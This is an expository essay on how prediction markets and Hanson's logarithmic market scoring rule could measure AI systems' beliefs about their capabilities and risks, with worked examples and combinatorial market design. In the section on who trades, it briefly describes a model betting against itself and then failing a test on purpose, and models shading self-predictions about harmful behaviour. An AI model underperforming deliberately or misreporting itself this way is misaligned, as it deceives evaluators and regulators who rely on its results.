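# Can prediction markets reveal what AI systems believe about their own capabilities and risks?

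## What would it mean to read an AI system's beliefs from a prediction market?

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. It is worth about 70 cents to someone who gives the event a 70% chance, so a price of 70 cents suggests that the traders, taken together, put the chance near 70%. Some of these markets have forecast well. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, reports that the Iowa Electronic Market came closer than major polls on US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and that markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight.

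AI systems now trade in prediction markets. A developer, insurer or regulator could therefore open a market on what a particular AI system can do or what harm it might cause, let AI systems bet in it, and treat the price as a measure of what those systems believe. Whether the price would be a trustworthy measure depends on how the market pays out, who trades in it, and what it means for an AI system to believe something.

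### How a bet becomes a probability

The economist Robin Hanson, whose designs appear in most work on this subject, used a simple example to explain where the contracts come from. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990), a bank takes $10 and issues two coupons, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and one worth $10 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay, so the bank runs no risk. The buyer can keep one coupon and sell the other. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the market's temporary consensus is a 32% chance of rain.

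Now take a question about an AI system: "Will model M solve at least 60% of task set T when tested next month?" Suppose the $1 contract costs 40 cents. A buyer gains 60 cents if M clears the bar and loses 40 cents if M falls short. For a trader who gives M a probability p of clearing it, the expected profit is

0.60p − 0.40(1 − p) = p − 0.40.

A trader who cares only about expected profit buys when p, the trader's probability that AI system M clears the bar, is above the price of 0.40, and sells when p is below it. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and the trader has a reason to continue until the price reaches p or the money runs out. The price represents the chance that M clears the bar, not the share of tasks M will solve. A market can estimate the likely score by listing several bars. If "at least 60%" trades at 45 cents and "at least 70%" at 20 cents, the traders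 put a 25% chance on a score of at least 60% but below 70%.

The subject model, M, is the AI system that the question is about. A trader is any person or AI system that buys and sells. The sponsor sets up the market and pays for it to get the estimate. Resolution is the later decision about which outcome occurred and which contracts pay. In Hanson's 1990 proposal, an author words the claim, a separate organisation agrees in advance to judge it, and a bank holds the stakes. For the question about M, an outside testing body could run T and publish the score. The claim's author would still have to specify which version of M counts, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets.

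A sponsor has to pay because, without outside money, one trader's gain is another's loss. Hanson points out that if only one person knows anything about an event, and everyone else is aware of their own ignorance, an ordinary market cannot get that person's information, because nobody sensible will take the other side of the trade. A market on the private quirks of one AI model could easily have this problem. A subsidy lets traders profit from gathering information. In a hypothetical example from the 1990 paper, a foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino, and a laboratory spends about $300,000 on a measurement, trades on the result before publishing it, and makes $400,000. The equivalent for M would be a trader who pays to run M on practice tasks that resemble T.

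### Hanson's part in the history

Hanson began writing about speculative markets as a way to pool information around 1988, while working on AI in Silicon Valley, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026), on the blog Overcoming Bias. The 1990 paper named the proposal "idea futures". George Mason University's staff biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, describes him as a principal architect of the first internal corporate market, at the software project Xanadu in 1990, of the web-based Foresight Exchange from 1994, and of the Policy Analysis Market, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2001 to 2003. His 2003 paper set out the market scoring rule, in which each trader replaces the current estimate and earns money for improving it, with the sponsor covering the cost. Between 2010 and 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded two combinatorial markets, where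 people could bet on combinations of events as well as single ones. DAGGRE covered world events and had about 100 open questions and 300 users a month, according to slides by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013), *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology and aimed for ten times as many of each; IARPA's *ForeST* page describes it as the largest forecasting tournament in its field. Neither project started out paying for accuracy, so they tested the market mechanism more than the incentive. DAGGRE paid users regardless of their results, and SciCast launched under a ban on money and prizes, which Hanson regretted in the Overcoming Bias post *Announcing: SciCast*.

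Today's large exchanges mostly match buyers with sellers instead of using Hanson's automated market maker. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* describes pairing someone who pays 70 cents for Yes with someone who pays 30 cents for No, and on Polymarket a new question has no price until two such orders meet. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared the two designs using more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. It found Hanson's more accurate, particularly where few people had traded, as would probably be the case in a market on one model's test score.

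### What counts as a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. A market needs only a narrower kind of belief, a probability that guides the system's choices, whatever the system says when asked. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a stated probability to count as this kind of belief. First, it should include everything about the outcome that the system uses in deciding, so that an observer who knows the stated probability learns nothing more about the outcome from the system's action. Second, as the probability rises, the system should shift towards choices that do better if the event occurs. A model can fail both conditions, since training might teach it to state distorted probabilities while its decisions follow something else.

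Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether a patient has kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game, and how a social science experiment came out. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single hidden number for each case from some of the answers and checked whether it predicted the others. It predicted them well for the most capable models, and one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. For weak models, it had much less. "Belief" therefore seems a fair word for what capable models have, at least on one-off questions like these.

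Stated probabilities did well on those questions, but none of the questions was about the model answering, so a sponsor may not be able to skip the market and just ask M about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own conduct. The answers mostly described AI assistants in general, and on harmful behaviours they were 15 percentage points lower than answers to the same question about a generic AI agent. The models may not know how they would behave, or they may know and shade their answers. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate these explanations, and the difference is crucial for the market proposal because rewarding accuracy might stop the shading but cannot by itself supply knowledge that a model lacks.

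### Honest traders and accurate prices

People who call a market "truthful" can mean that each trader reports its own belief or that the final price is accurate. A single outcome cannot establish accuracy, since an event forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten. Accuracy has to be tested over many contracts, where those priced near 70 cents should pay out about 70% of the time.

A market price can be wrong even when every trader is honest. Suppose five models have all learned from the same inflated coverage of M and related models. Each sincerely gives M an 80% chance of reaching the bar, and they trade the price to 80 cents, but across fifty such contracts, only half pay out. As Yamin and colleagues put it, a decision maker can hold inaccurate beliefs in good faith.

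A market's price can also be accurate when some of its traders are dishonest. Suppose M's developer buys Yes up to 85 cents because a high number looks good in the press, and two evaluators who have tried M on similar tasks sell until the price is back at 50 cents. That price may be accurate even though the developer traded for publicity. M may not have traded at all, in which case the price is no evidence of what M believes.

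The kind of truthfulness that matters depends on the sponsor's purpose. A regulator deciding whether M is fit for release wants an accurate price and need not care where it came from. A researcher who suspects M of concealing an ability wants M's honest report, and an accurate price produced by other traders is useful mainly for checking M's answer.

### Who trades on whom

The most literal way to read M's beliefs from a market is to let M bet on its own performance. If M has information about its abilities that nobody else has, only this arrangement can collect it directly. But M also sits the test, so it could bet on No and then fail on purpose. A subtler problem is that copies of M given different text may hold different beliefs, and could trade against each other. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability from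 each starting point. Roughly half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had begun.

Alternatively, other models can trade on M while M stays out, so that M has no money on a result it directly controls. The loss of inside knowledge may be small. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, what other models predicted about themselves matched the target model's behaviour at least as well as the target's own predictions did. But the sponsor gets the opinion of M's peers rather than M's own. Simulated markets in which software agents trade are called artificial prediction markets, and *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews several designs. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), three language models trade in such a market for six rounds, under Hanson's logarithmic rule, on whether an invented company will reach a profit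 target.

Finally, AI systems and humans can trade in the same market, and they already do so with real money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026, in categories that included rankings of AI models. It later had them trade on Polymarket too. The models lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi and about 1% on average on Polymarket. Accounts of that size barely move prices on a big exchange, so the prices mostly reflected other traders. Anyone who wanted to know what the six models believed would have had to look at their orders.

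### What the proposal needs

The question about M and task set T is close to the easiest case. It resolves in a month based on a number, and a sponsor can ask dozens of similar questions to learn which traders are accurate. "Will M cause a serious incident within a year?" is much harder. Someone has to decide what counts as serious and whether M caused it. If the true chance is 2%, traders who say 1% and 4% will usually look equally accurate because no incident will have occurred. A high price might also lead the developer to withdraw M, which would prevent the incident and make the forecast look mistaken.

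For either question, the sponsor needs five things:

- At least one trader knows something relevant, or can find it out for less than the market pays.
- The payoff moves the trader. With people, money usually does. With a language model, winnings that exist only in the prompt may be just more text, and Yamin and colleagues avoid assuming that a model wants any particular reward, partly because it is hard to offer one credibly in a simulation.
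- The trader cannot do better by misleading the other traders, or by changing the outcome, than by trading on its belief. M's control over its own score puts this in doubt whenever M holds a position.
- The traders' errors are not all the same. Ten models with one shared blind spot can agree closely and still be wrong, and none of them will see a profit in correcting the price.
- Somebody can check the outcome. Hanson's design assumes variables that people can verify afterwards with little controversy, and even capability questions can fall short of that. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI model resolve by Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer, and a review of the exchanges in Asterisk (2026) judged such markets too poor to guide anyone's decision.

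## How does the logarithmic market scoring rule reward honest reports?

A sponsor who wants one forecaster's probability can get it without a market by asking for a number and, once the outcome is known, paying by a formula agreed in advance. It is hard to find a formula that doesn't encourage exaggeration. Suppose the question is again whether model M will solve at least 60% of task set T. The sponsor pays r dollars if M does and 1 − r dollars if it doesn't, where r is the reported probability. This formula pays most for confident answers that turn out right, but it also encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.80 expects 0.80r + 0.20(1 − r) = 0.20 + 0.60r dollars. This rises with r, so the forecaster does best by reporting 1.

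### Paying one forecaster

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula without this flaw: the expected payment is highest when the report equals the belief. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic version in 1952. Apart from a fixed fee, which keeps the forecaster from always owing money, it pays

b log r if the answer is yes, and b log(1 − r) if the answer is no.

Here log is the natural logarithm and b is a positive number that sets the size of the stakes. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects

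E(r) = b[p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r)].

The slope of this curve as r changes is

b[p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)] = b(p − r) / [r(1 − r)].

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p. The expected payment therefore has a single peak at r = p, and any report other than the honest one has a lower expected payment.

Other formulas pass the same test, including a quadratic rule that Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule. When a question has three or more possible answers, it is the only proper rule whose payment depends solely on the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that came true. The sponsor can then use the same scores to pay forecasters and to compare them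 by standard statistical methods. A drawback is that a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens owes an infinite amount.

A proper scoring rule can reward research as well as honesty. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) attributes this to the shape of an honest forecaster's expected payment, which is lowest for middling probabilities and curves upward towards 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.50 and could run M on some practice tasks, whose results will move the forecaster to 0.80 or 0.20 with equal chances. If b is 100, running the tasks raises the expected payment by $19.30, so they are worth running if they cost less than that.

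### Replacing the last report

The sponsor could pay several forecasters separately, but the cost would grow with each one and their answers would disagree. Merging the answers afterwards is difficult. Hanson cites a result that any merging method meeting two of three reasonable conditions must copy one forecaster's estimate. The first condition is that if every forecaster thinks two events are independent, they should be independent in the merged estimate. The second is that the merged estimate should be the same whether new evidence arrives before or after the merging. The third is that it should be the same whether someone drops a variable before or after the merging.

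Hanson's solution was to keep a single public report and let anyone replace it. Whoever does so receives the score of the new report minus the score of the old one. If outcome i happens, the trader who changed its probability from r_old to r_new receives

b log r_new − b log r_old = b log(r_new / r_old).

The trader can't alter the old report, so subtracting its score doesn't change which new report is best for the trader, which is still the one that matches their belief. A trader who agrees with the current report can leave it alone and get nothing, while one who disagrees expects to profit by changing it. Because the payment can be negative, Hanson has each trader deposit the most they could lose.

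The table follows three traders through the question about M, with b = 100 and an opening report of 0.50. Amounts are in dollars.

| Trader | Change in the report | Payment if M clears the bar | Payment if M falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 to 0.80 | +47.0 | −91.6 |
| B | 0.80 to 0.60 | −28.8 | +69.3 |
| C | 0.60 to 0.70 | +15.4 | −28.8 |
| All three | 0.50 to 0.70 | +33.6 | −51.1 |

The bottom row is what the sponsor would have paid a single trader who moved the report straight from 0.50 to 0.70. Each intermediate score appears twice, once as a credit to the trader who made that report and once as a charge to the trader who replaced it, so it cancels:

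[s(r₁) − s(r₀)] + [s(r₂) − s(r₁)] + … + [s(r_T) − s(r_{T−1})] = s(r_T) − s(r₀).

The sponsor pays a thousand traders no more in total than it would pay a single trader who ended at the same report. In this example, the sponsor collects $51.10 if M falls short, because the traders together will have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

### The same rule as a market maker

Most people find it easier to buy and sell contracts than to edit a probability. The LMSR, Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, has an equivalent form in which a program called a market maker sells shares that pay $1 each if their outcome occurs. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, consider this form the most natural one to implement. The program keeps a count q_i of the shares it has sold in each outcome i, and a cost function turns those counts into the total that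 traders have paid, up to a constant:

C(q) = b log(Σ exp(q_i/b)).

A trade that changes the counts from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase of outcome i is

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b).

These prices add up to 1. The two forms also pay the same amount. Taking the logarithm of the price formula and rearranging it gives q_i − C(q) = b log p_i. If outcome i happens, a trader's profit is the number of winning shares it bought minus what it paid, or (q_i′ − q_i) − [C(q′) − C(q)]. By the rearranged formula, this equals b log(p_i′/p_i), the payment for replacing a report.

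Trader A, who believes 0.80, can now make the same trade with shares. At the start nobody holds any, so both prices are 0.50. To bring Yes to 0.80, A buys 138.6 Yes shares for $91.60. The average price is 66 cents because the price climbs as A buys. If M clears the bar, the shares pay $138.60 and A is $47.00 ahead. If M falls short, A loses the $91.60. At A's own belief the expected gain is

0.80 × 47.0 − 0.20 × 91.6 = $19.30.

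Suppose A exaggerates and takes the price to 0.90. The extra shares cost between 80 and 90 cents each, and A thinks each is worth 80. A now stands to gain $58.80 or lose $160.90, and the expected gain drops to $14.80. Stopping at 0.70 also reduces the expected gain, to $16.70, because A passes up shares that cost less than 80 cents.

### What the sponsor pays for

For any belief p and old price p₀, the honest trader's expected gain is

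b[p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

The expression in brackets is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the belief and the old price. It measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only when they match. For trader A it is 0.193, and multiplying by b = 100 gives $19.30. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) extends the result to markets on quantities such as averages. *LOPMM*, a design for pricing bundles of bets, shows that if the closing prices are the right probabilities, the sponsor's expected loss is b times the relative entropy between the closing and opening prices, so the sponsor in effect pays for how much trading improved its estimate.

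Small corrections earn very little. A trader who believes 0.55 when the price is 0.50 expects to make 50 cents. This trader disagrees with the price by a sixth as much as A does, but expects only about a fortieth of A's gain. An AI system that had to spend a dollar on computing to find such an error would lose money on average by doing so.

The sponsor's actual, rather than expected, loss is b log(closing price/opening price), where both prices are for the outcome that occurred. A closing price can't exceed 1, so if all n outcomes start at 1/n, the loss can't exceed b log n, however many people trade. For the question about M, the limit is 100 log 2, or about $69. With ten possible score ranges instead of two outcomes, it would be about $230.

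Equal opening prices minimize the sponsor's worst-case loss, but they can waste money when the sponsor already has a good estimate. Suppose the sponsor thinks a serious incident is 2% likely. If the price opens at 0.50, the first trader to lower it to 0.02 collects $67.30 when no incident happens, mostly for telling the sponsor what it already knew. Hanson advises opening at the sponsor's own belief. The worst-case loss is then much larger, $391.20 if an incident occurs after traders have become sure of it, but the expected loss is at most $9.80 by the sponsor's own probabilities.

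### When the price stops short of the belief

The argument that the rule rewards honesty assumes four things about the trader. It must be risk-neutral, so that a 50% chance of $100 is worth the same to it as a certain $50. It must have enough money to cover any loss. It must trade only once, since a trader who plans to return might gain by misleading others first. Finally, it must have no other stake in the event. In an example from Wang and Yu, a car owner who sees a 1% chance of losing the car still pays $125 for $10,000 of insurance, a price that implies a 1.25% chance. When all four conditions hold, the trader stops trading when the price matches its belief. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* calls this price the "myopically optimal price".

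Trading once is common in practice. Hassoun (2026), in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, examined 5.2 million trades on Polymarket and found that 74.7% of wallets' visits to a market consisted of a single trade. However, one trader can own several wallets, and institutions that trade systematically account for most of the money. An AI system that watches a market around the clock would have many more chances to trade again than a person who checks it occasionally.

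A risk-averse trader moves the price only part of the way to their belief, so the new price understates how much they disagreed with the old one. Abernethy and colleagues calculated where such a trader stops if their risk aversion, a, doesn't change with wealth. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the final price is a weighted average of the trader's belief and the old price. The belief gets weight 1/(1 + ab), where b is the market's liquidity parameter, and the old price gets the rest.

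Suppose trader A has a = 0.01, which means A would barely accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $49. With b = 100, A's belief and the old price get equal weight, so A stops at 0.67 instead of 0.80. A won't raise the price further on a second visit, because the shares A already holds make A trade as if A's belief were lower. A new trader with the same belief and caution would raise it from there to 0.74.

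A sponsor who knew a could work backwards from 0.67 to 0.80. Hassoun proposes a correction of this kind based on how fast prices move, but prices can move slowly because traders are cautious or because their beliefs change slowly, and there is no way to tell which from prices alone. Another problem is that Hassoun's estimates come from Polymarket, which doesn't use an LMSR. Hanson mentions an older remedy, which is to pay traders in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that even a cautious trader wants to maximize the expected number of tickets. This works for one forecaster, but Fortnow and Sami (2012) report in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* that in a version for a sequence of traders, expected profits shrink exponentially as traders are added, and that no design for arbitrary risk aversion can avoid this.

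A small budget has a similar effect. With $50 to lose, a risk-neutral trader who believes 0.80 can raise the price from 0.50 only to 0.70. On a yes/no question, the price still moves towards the trader's belief, and other traders can move it the rest of the way. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) proves that under the LMSR, traders with the same belief can move the price as far as one trader with their combined budget. Reaching 0.80 therefore takes $91.60 in total, whether it comes from one trader or fifty. The quadratic version lacks this property in general.

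With three or more outcomes, a small budget can completely hide part of a trader's belief. Fortnow and Sami proved that no smooth scoring rule can guarantee that a trader on a limited budget moves the prices straight towards its belief. Suppose the sponsor divides M's possible score into high, middle and low ranges, each priced at one third. One trader gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. With $20 each and b = 100, either trader would leave the prices at 0.454, 0.273 and 0.273. The sponsor learns that the trader expects a high score, but can't tell whether it thinks a middle or a low score is more likely. In Fortnow and Sami's alternative, traders deposit and declare their budgets, and the mechanism then moves the prices to a mixture of the old prices and the reported belief.

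### Choosing b

The liquidity parameter b affects the sponsor's risk, the traders' incentive and the money needed to move the price. The table compares three values of b when the price opens at 0.50 and a trader believes the probability is 0.80. The cautious trader again has a = 0.01.

| | b = 10 | b = 100 | b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's largest possible loss | $6.93 | $69.30 | $693 |
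| Money needed to reach 0.80 | $9.16 | $91.60 | $916 |
| Expected gain from reaching 0.80 | $1.93 | $19.30 | $193 |
| Price where a cautious trader stops | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Price a $50 budget can reach | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

With a large b, traders can earn a lot from research, but those with little money or appetite for risk barely move the price. A small b lets those traders express their beliefs, but research earns almost nothing and small trades move the price sharply. In Wang and Yu's example with b = 1, buying a single share for 62 cents moves the price from 50 to 73 cents. With b = 100, buying one share would move it by a quarter of a cent.

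Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, found a less obvious drawback of a small b. They studied risk-averse traders who return repeatedly, and compared the LMSR price with the price the traders would reach by dealing only with each other. When b is small, the price needs more trades to settle, because each trader moves it a long way while taking on only a small position. But increasing b leaves the final price further from the one traders would reach on their own, so even a sponsor with unlimited money would not want the largest possible b.

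No formula settles the choice of b in practice, and Chen and Pennock (2010) call it "more art than science" in *Designing Markets for Prediction*. With a fixed b, a trade of a given size shifts the log-odds as much after a thousand trades as after none, even though the later price may contain far more information. Chen and Pennock describe a variant in which b grows as traders buy more shares, but its prices can add up to more than 1, so the sponsor can no longer read them directly as probabilities. Replacing the logarithm doesn't remove the trade-off between limiting losses and making prices hard to move. Their earlier work on utility-based market makers shows that, for a given limit on losses, no design in that class can be harder to move than another at every price.

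### One trader or many

Hanson's main claim for the LMSR is that it works as a scoring rule when one person trades and as a market when many do. The first part follows from the payment formula, since a lone trader receives an ordinary score minus a constant. That trader also needs nobody to take the other side, unlike a trader on an exchange that matches orders. Fortnow and Sami give two examples from such an exchange, the betting site Intrade, in January 2012. On whether Barack Obama would win re-election, the best offers to buy and sell implied probabilities of 53.3% and 53.9%. On whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney, the offers implied 15.1% and 99.0%, which left an observer with almost no estimate. An LMSR would have shown a single probability for each question.

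The LMSR lets many traders trade with one another through the market maker while the sponsor covers any losses the market maker makes, but it doesn't ensure that the final price combines what the traders know. If traders A, B and C are risk-neutral and ignore what they might learn from the price, each moves it to their own probability estimate. The price ends at 0.70 if C, whose estimate is 0.70, trades last, but at 0.80 if A, whose estimate is 0.80, does. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) shows that when such traders keep returning, the price can swing between their beliefs without settling.

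The result improves if traders learn from the price. Abernethy and colleagues consider traders who each have a private sample of the same size and know how many people traded before them. Suppose a contract pays if M solves one more task from a pool. A, B and C have each tried M on the same number of tasks from that pool and seen success rates of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70. Each trader weights the current price by the number of samples already in it. If the opening price of 0.50 counts as one sample, the final price is the average of all four numbers, 0.65, whatever order the traders came in. Abernethy and colleagues recommend that the market publish the number of earlier traders, because traders need it to calculate the weight.

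Risk aversion hides each trader's belief, but it can also cause the market to average traders' beliefs together. Cautious traders stop before moving the price all the way to their own beliefs, so the previous price still affects the new one. If they trade repeatedly, the price settles at a weighted combination of their beliefs and the opening price, with more weight on the beliefs of traders willing to bear more risk. This weighting helps a sponsor only if the bolder traders are at least as well informed as the others.

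The sponsor's subsidy becomes less useful once a market is busy, because enough traders are quoting their own prices that nobody needs a subsidised program to trade against. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched to matching traders' orders with each other.

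## What does a combinatorial market add, and what does it cost to run?

A contract on "Will model M cause a serious incident within a year?" gives a regulator a single probability, but the regulator often needs the probability under specific conditions. For example, M's developer may keep the model on its own servers or release it openly, so that anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. If the contract trades at 6 cents, traders may think the risk is 6% in either case, or they may think it is 10% after an open release and 2% otherwise. A regulator deciding whether to permit the release needs to know which. It may also want to add further conditions. For instance, it could ask for the chance of an incident given that the developer releases M openly and that M passes a hazardous-skill test (meaning that M can, say, help a novice grow a dangerous virus).

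A combinatorial market keeps one probability distribution over all combinations of conditions and outcomes and calculates every price from it. A sponsor could instead open a separate market for each condition and refund all bets if the condition fails, but every new condition would multiply the number of markets, each would need informed traders, and nothing would keep their prices consistent.

### One distribution for every question

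Release, the hazardous-skill test and an incident are three yes/no variables, so they have eight possible combinations, or states. The joint distribution gives each state a probability, and the eight probabilities add up to 1. Any other probability is a sum of these or a ratio of sums. For instance, the chance of an incident given a pass and a release is the probability of all three divided by the probability of a pass and a release.

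With N yes/no variables, there are 2^N states. A bet can pay out on any set of states, so there are 2^(2^N) events to bet on. Three variables give 256 possible events.

The table leaves out the test to keep the example small. The market starts with b = 100 and a 0.50 probability of release. The probability of an incident starts at 0.10 if release happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. A trader thinks 0.10 is too low and raises it to 0.20.

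| State | Probability before | Probability after | Trader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, incident | 0.05 | 0.10 | +$69.3 |
| Release, no incident | 0.45 | 0.40 | −$11.8 |
| No release, incident | 0.01 | 0.01 | $0 |
| No release, no incident | 0.49 | 0.49 | $0 |

The payoffs follow the usual LMSR formula, b times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) shows that the formula for a conditional bet can use the conditional probabilities directly. Suppose b is 100 and a trader raises the probability of an event, given that M is released, from 0.10 to 0.20. If M is released, the trader's payoff is 100 log(0.20/0.10) = 69.3 if the event happens and 100 log(0.80/0.90) = −11.8 if it doesn't. If the developer never releases M, the trader neither gains nor loses.

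The bet also changes other prices. The overall chance of an incident rises from 6% to 11%. Suppose the market also covers a new licensing law, and its prices imply that the law has a 40% chance of passing after an incident and a 10% chance otherwise, whether or not the developer releases M. The price of the law then rises from 11.8 to 13.3 cents. In separate markets, that price would have moved only if somebody had noticed the connection and traded on it.

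Bets on unlikely conditions earn very little. If the trader is right about the 0.20, the bet is worth $4.44 on average when release happens, so it is worth $2.22 if release has a 50% chance and 22 cents if release has a 5% chance. Unless a sponsor raises b, it therefore offers traders almost nothing for information about a dangerous action that nobody expects the developer to take.

Readers can also easily mistake a conditional price for the effect of releasing M. A careful developer will mostly release models whose private test results look reassuring, so the risk when release happens may be low even if forcing a release tomorrow would be dangerous. Hanson thinks estimates conditional on a decision can serve as fairly direct advice about what to choose, but they become harder to interpret if the price itself determines the choice.

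### Why the combinations need no extra subsidy

Hanson showed that under the logarithmic rule, with b held fixed, a sponsor can expect to pay no more for a market with 2^N states than for N separate markets.

The argument uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

Suppose the sponsor opens the market at its own beliefs, with probability p_i for each state i, and the traders eventually become certain of the true state. If that state is i, the sponsor loses b log(1/p_i). Averaged over the states using the sponsor's own probabilities, the expected loss is b times H, the entropy of those probabilities.

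In the opening prices above, the entropy of release is 0.693 and the entropy of an incident is 0.227. Two separate markets with b = 100 would therefore cost the sponsor an expected $92.01. The entropy of the joint distribution is 0.905, so the combined market costs $90.47. The general reason is that

H(release, incident) = H(release) + H(incident given release),

and the last term is never more than H(incident), because learning whether release happened can't make a person more uncertain about incidents on average. The sponsor pays for what traders reveal about release, and then only for the uncertainty about incidents that remains. If the two variables are independent, the costs are equal. Adding a third variable repeats the argument.

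A sponsor with no opinion would open forty yes/no questions at 50%. With b = 100, the sponsor can lose at most $2,773, whether it runs forty separate markets or a single market with over a trillion states.

However, Hanson's result covers only the expected loss, and combining the markets can increase the largest possible loss. In the release example, the least likely state is an incident without a release, with a probability of 0.01. If that happens and the traders predict it, the combined market loses $460.50, whereas the two separate markets would lose a total of $350.70. A sponsor that has to keep enough cash for the worst case should plan for the larger figure.

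### Why the bet leaves the chance of release alone

The trader in the example had a view about what happens after release, but none about whether release would happen, so the bet should leave the market's estimate of release unchanged. The LMSR ensures this. A trader who bets only on what happens after release neither gains nor loses money if there is no release. By the payoff formula, that is possible only if the probability of every no-release state stays the same, so the probability of release doesn't change either.

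Other proper scoring rules lack this property because the payoff in one state also depends on the probabilities of the others. Suppose the market used Brier's quadratic rule and treated "no release" as a single state. A trader who raised the risk after release from 10% to 20%, without betting on release itself, would push the probability of release from 50% to about 52%. Hanson proved that with three or more states, only the logarithmic rule always avoids such side effects.

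He also proved that a bet on one event given another doesn't change the market's probabilities for further events given each combination of outcomes of those two. In the example, the chance of a licensing law given a release and an incident stays at 40%, and the prices still imply that release matters to the law only through incidents. An expert on misuse can therefore correct the chance of an incident after release, and an expert on legislation can correct the 40%, without either knowing the other's field. This may also be useful with AI traders if the sponsor gives different systems different documents or tools.

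### The trouble with computing prices

A combinatorial market may not need a larger subsidy, but it needs much more computation. The simplest market maker stores one number for every state and prices a contract by adding up the numbers for the states in which it pays. Hanson put the limit at about thirty yes/no variables, or a billion states, on the computers of 2003. Faster machines help only a little, since each new variable doubles the number of states.

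There is probably no fast pricing method that works for every combinatorial market. Pennock and Xia, in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (2012), note that LMSR pricing in these markets is #P-hard. It is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a type of logic puzzle for which no known fast method can always find even one. Designers have therefore had to make compromises.

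One option is to limit the bets. A knockout tournament with 64 teams has 63 games and about nine quintillion possible outcomes. Chen, Goel and Pennock, in *Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments*, made pricing manageable by allowing only certain natural bets, such as which team will win a particular game. Questions about AI risk don't have the tidy structure of a tournament.

A more flexible option is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly influences. For each variable, the market stores probabilities only for the combinations of values its "parents" can take, where parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Forty yes/no questions with at most three parents each need no more than 320 numbers, instead of over a trillion. Laskey and colleagues report that a SciCast network of 18 linked questions about sea ice, fish stocks and biodiversity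 needed about 1,500 probabilities, while a full table would have needed more than 200 billion.

To update prices after a bet, their software groups closely related variables into overlapping clusters, changes the numbers in one cluster, and then updates the neighbouring clusters to match. The computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, so the network must stay sparse. Because of this clustering, traders can freely make a conditional bet only when a single cluster contains all of its variables. A trader who spots a link between two distant questions has to add an arrow between them, which may enlarge the clusters and slow down the whole market. SciCast let traders add an arrow if they backed it with a large enough bet.

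This restriction could be serious for a sponsor interested in AI risk, because the surprising connections are the ones nobody drew at the start, and the market makes those hard to express.

The third possibility is to accept any bet and estimate its price. Predictalot, a public combinatorial market, did this by random sampling, but traders can exploit errors in the estimates. Suppose the market's exact prices are 0.50 for release and 0.20 for an incident given release. A contract on both should cost 10 cents, but the market estimates 12. A trader sells the contract for 12 cents and spends 10 of them on a fifth of a contract on release. The trader then exchanges that fifth, at the exact conditional price, for one full contract on release and an incident. The two positions cancel, and the trader keeps 2 cents whatever happens.

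If the errors follow a pattern, the trader can do this repeatedly. Hanson warned that this could turn the sponsor into a "money pump". *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) states that the loss from approximation errors could be infinite, but it also describes a framework for identifying which departures from exact pricing add no cost.

Hanson suggested running several market makers, each covering few enough variables to calculate its prices exactly. Two market makers may have different prices for a variable they share, and traders can profit from trades that bring those prices together. Each market maker has a fixed maximum loss, so the sponsor's total loss is also capped.

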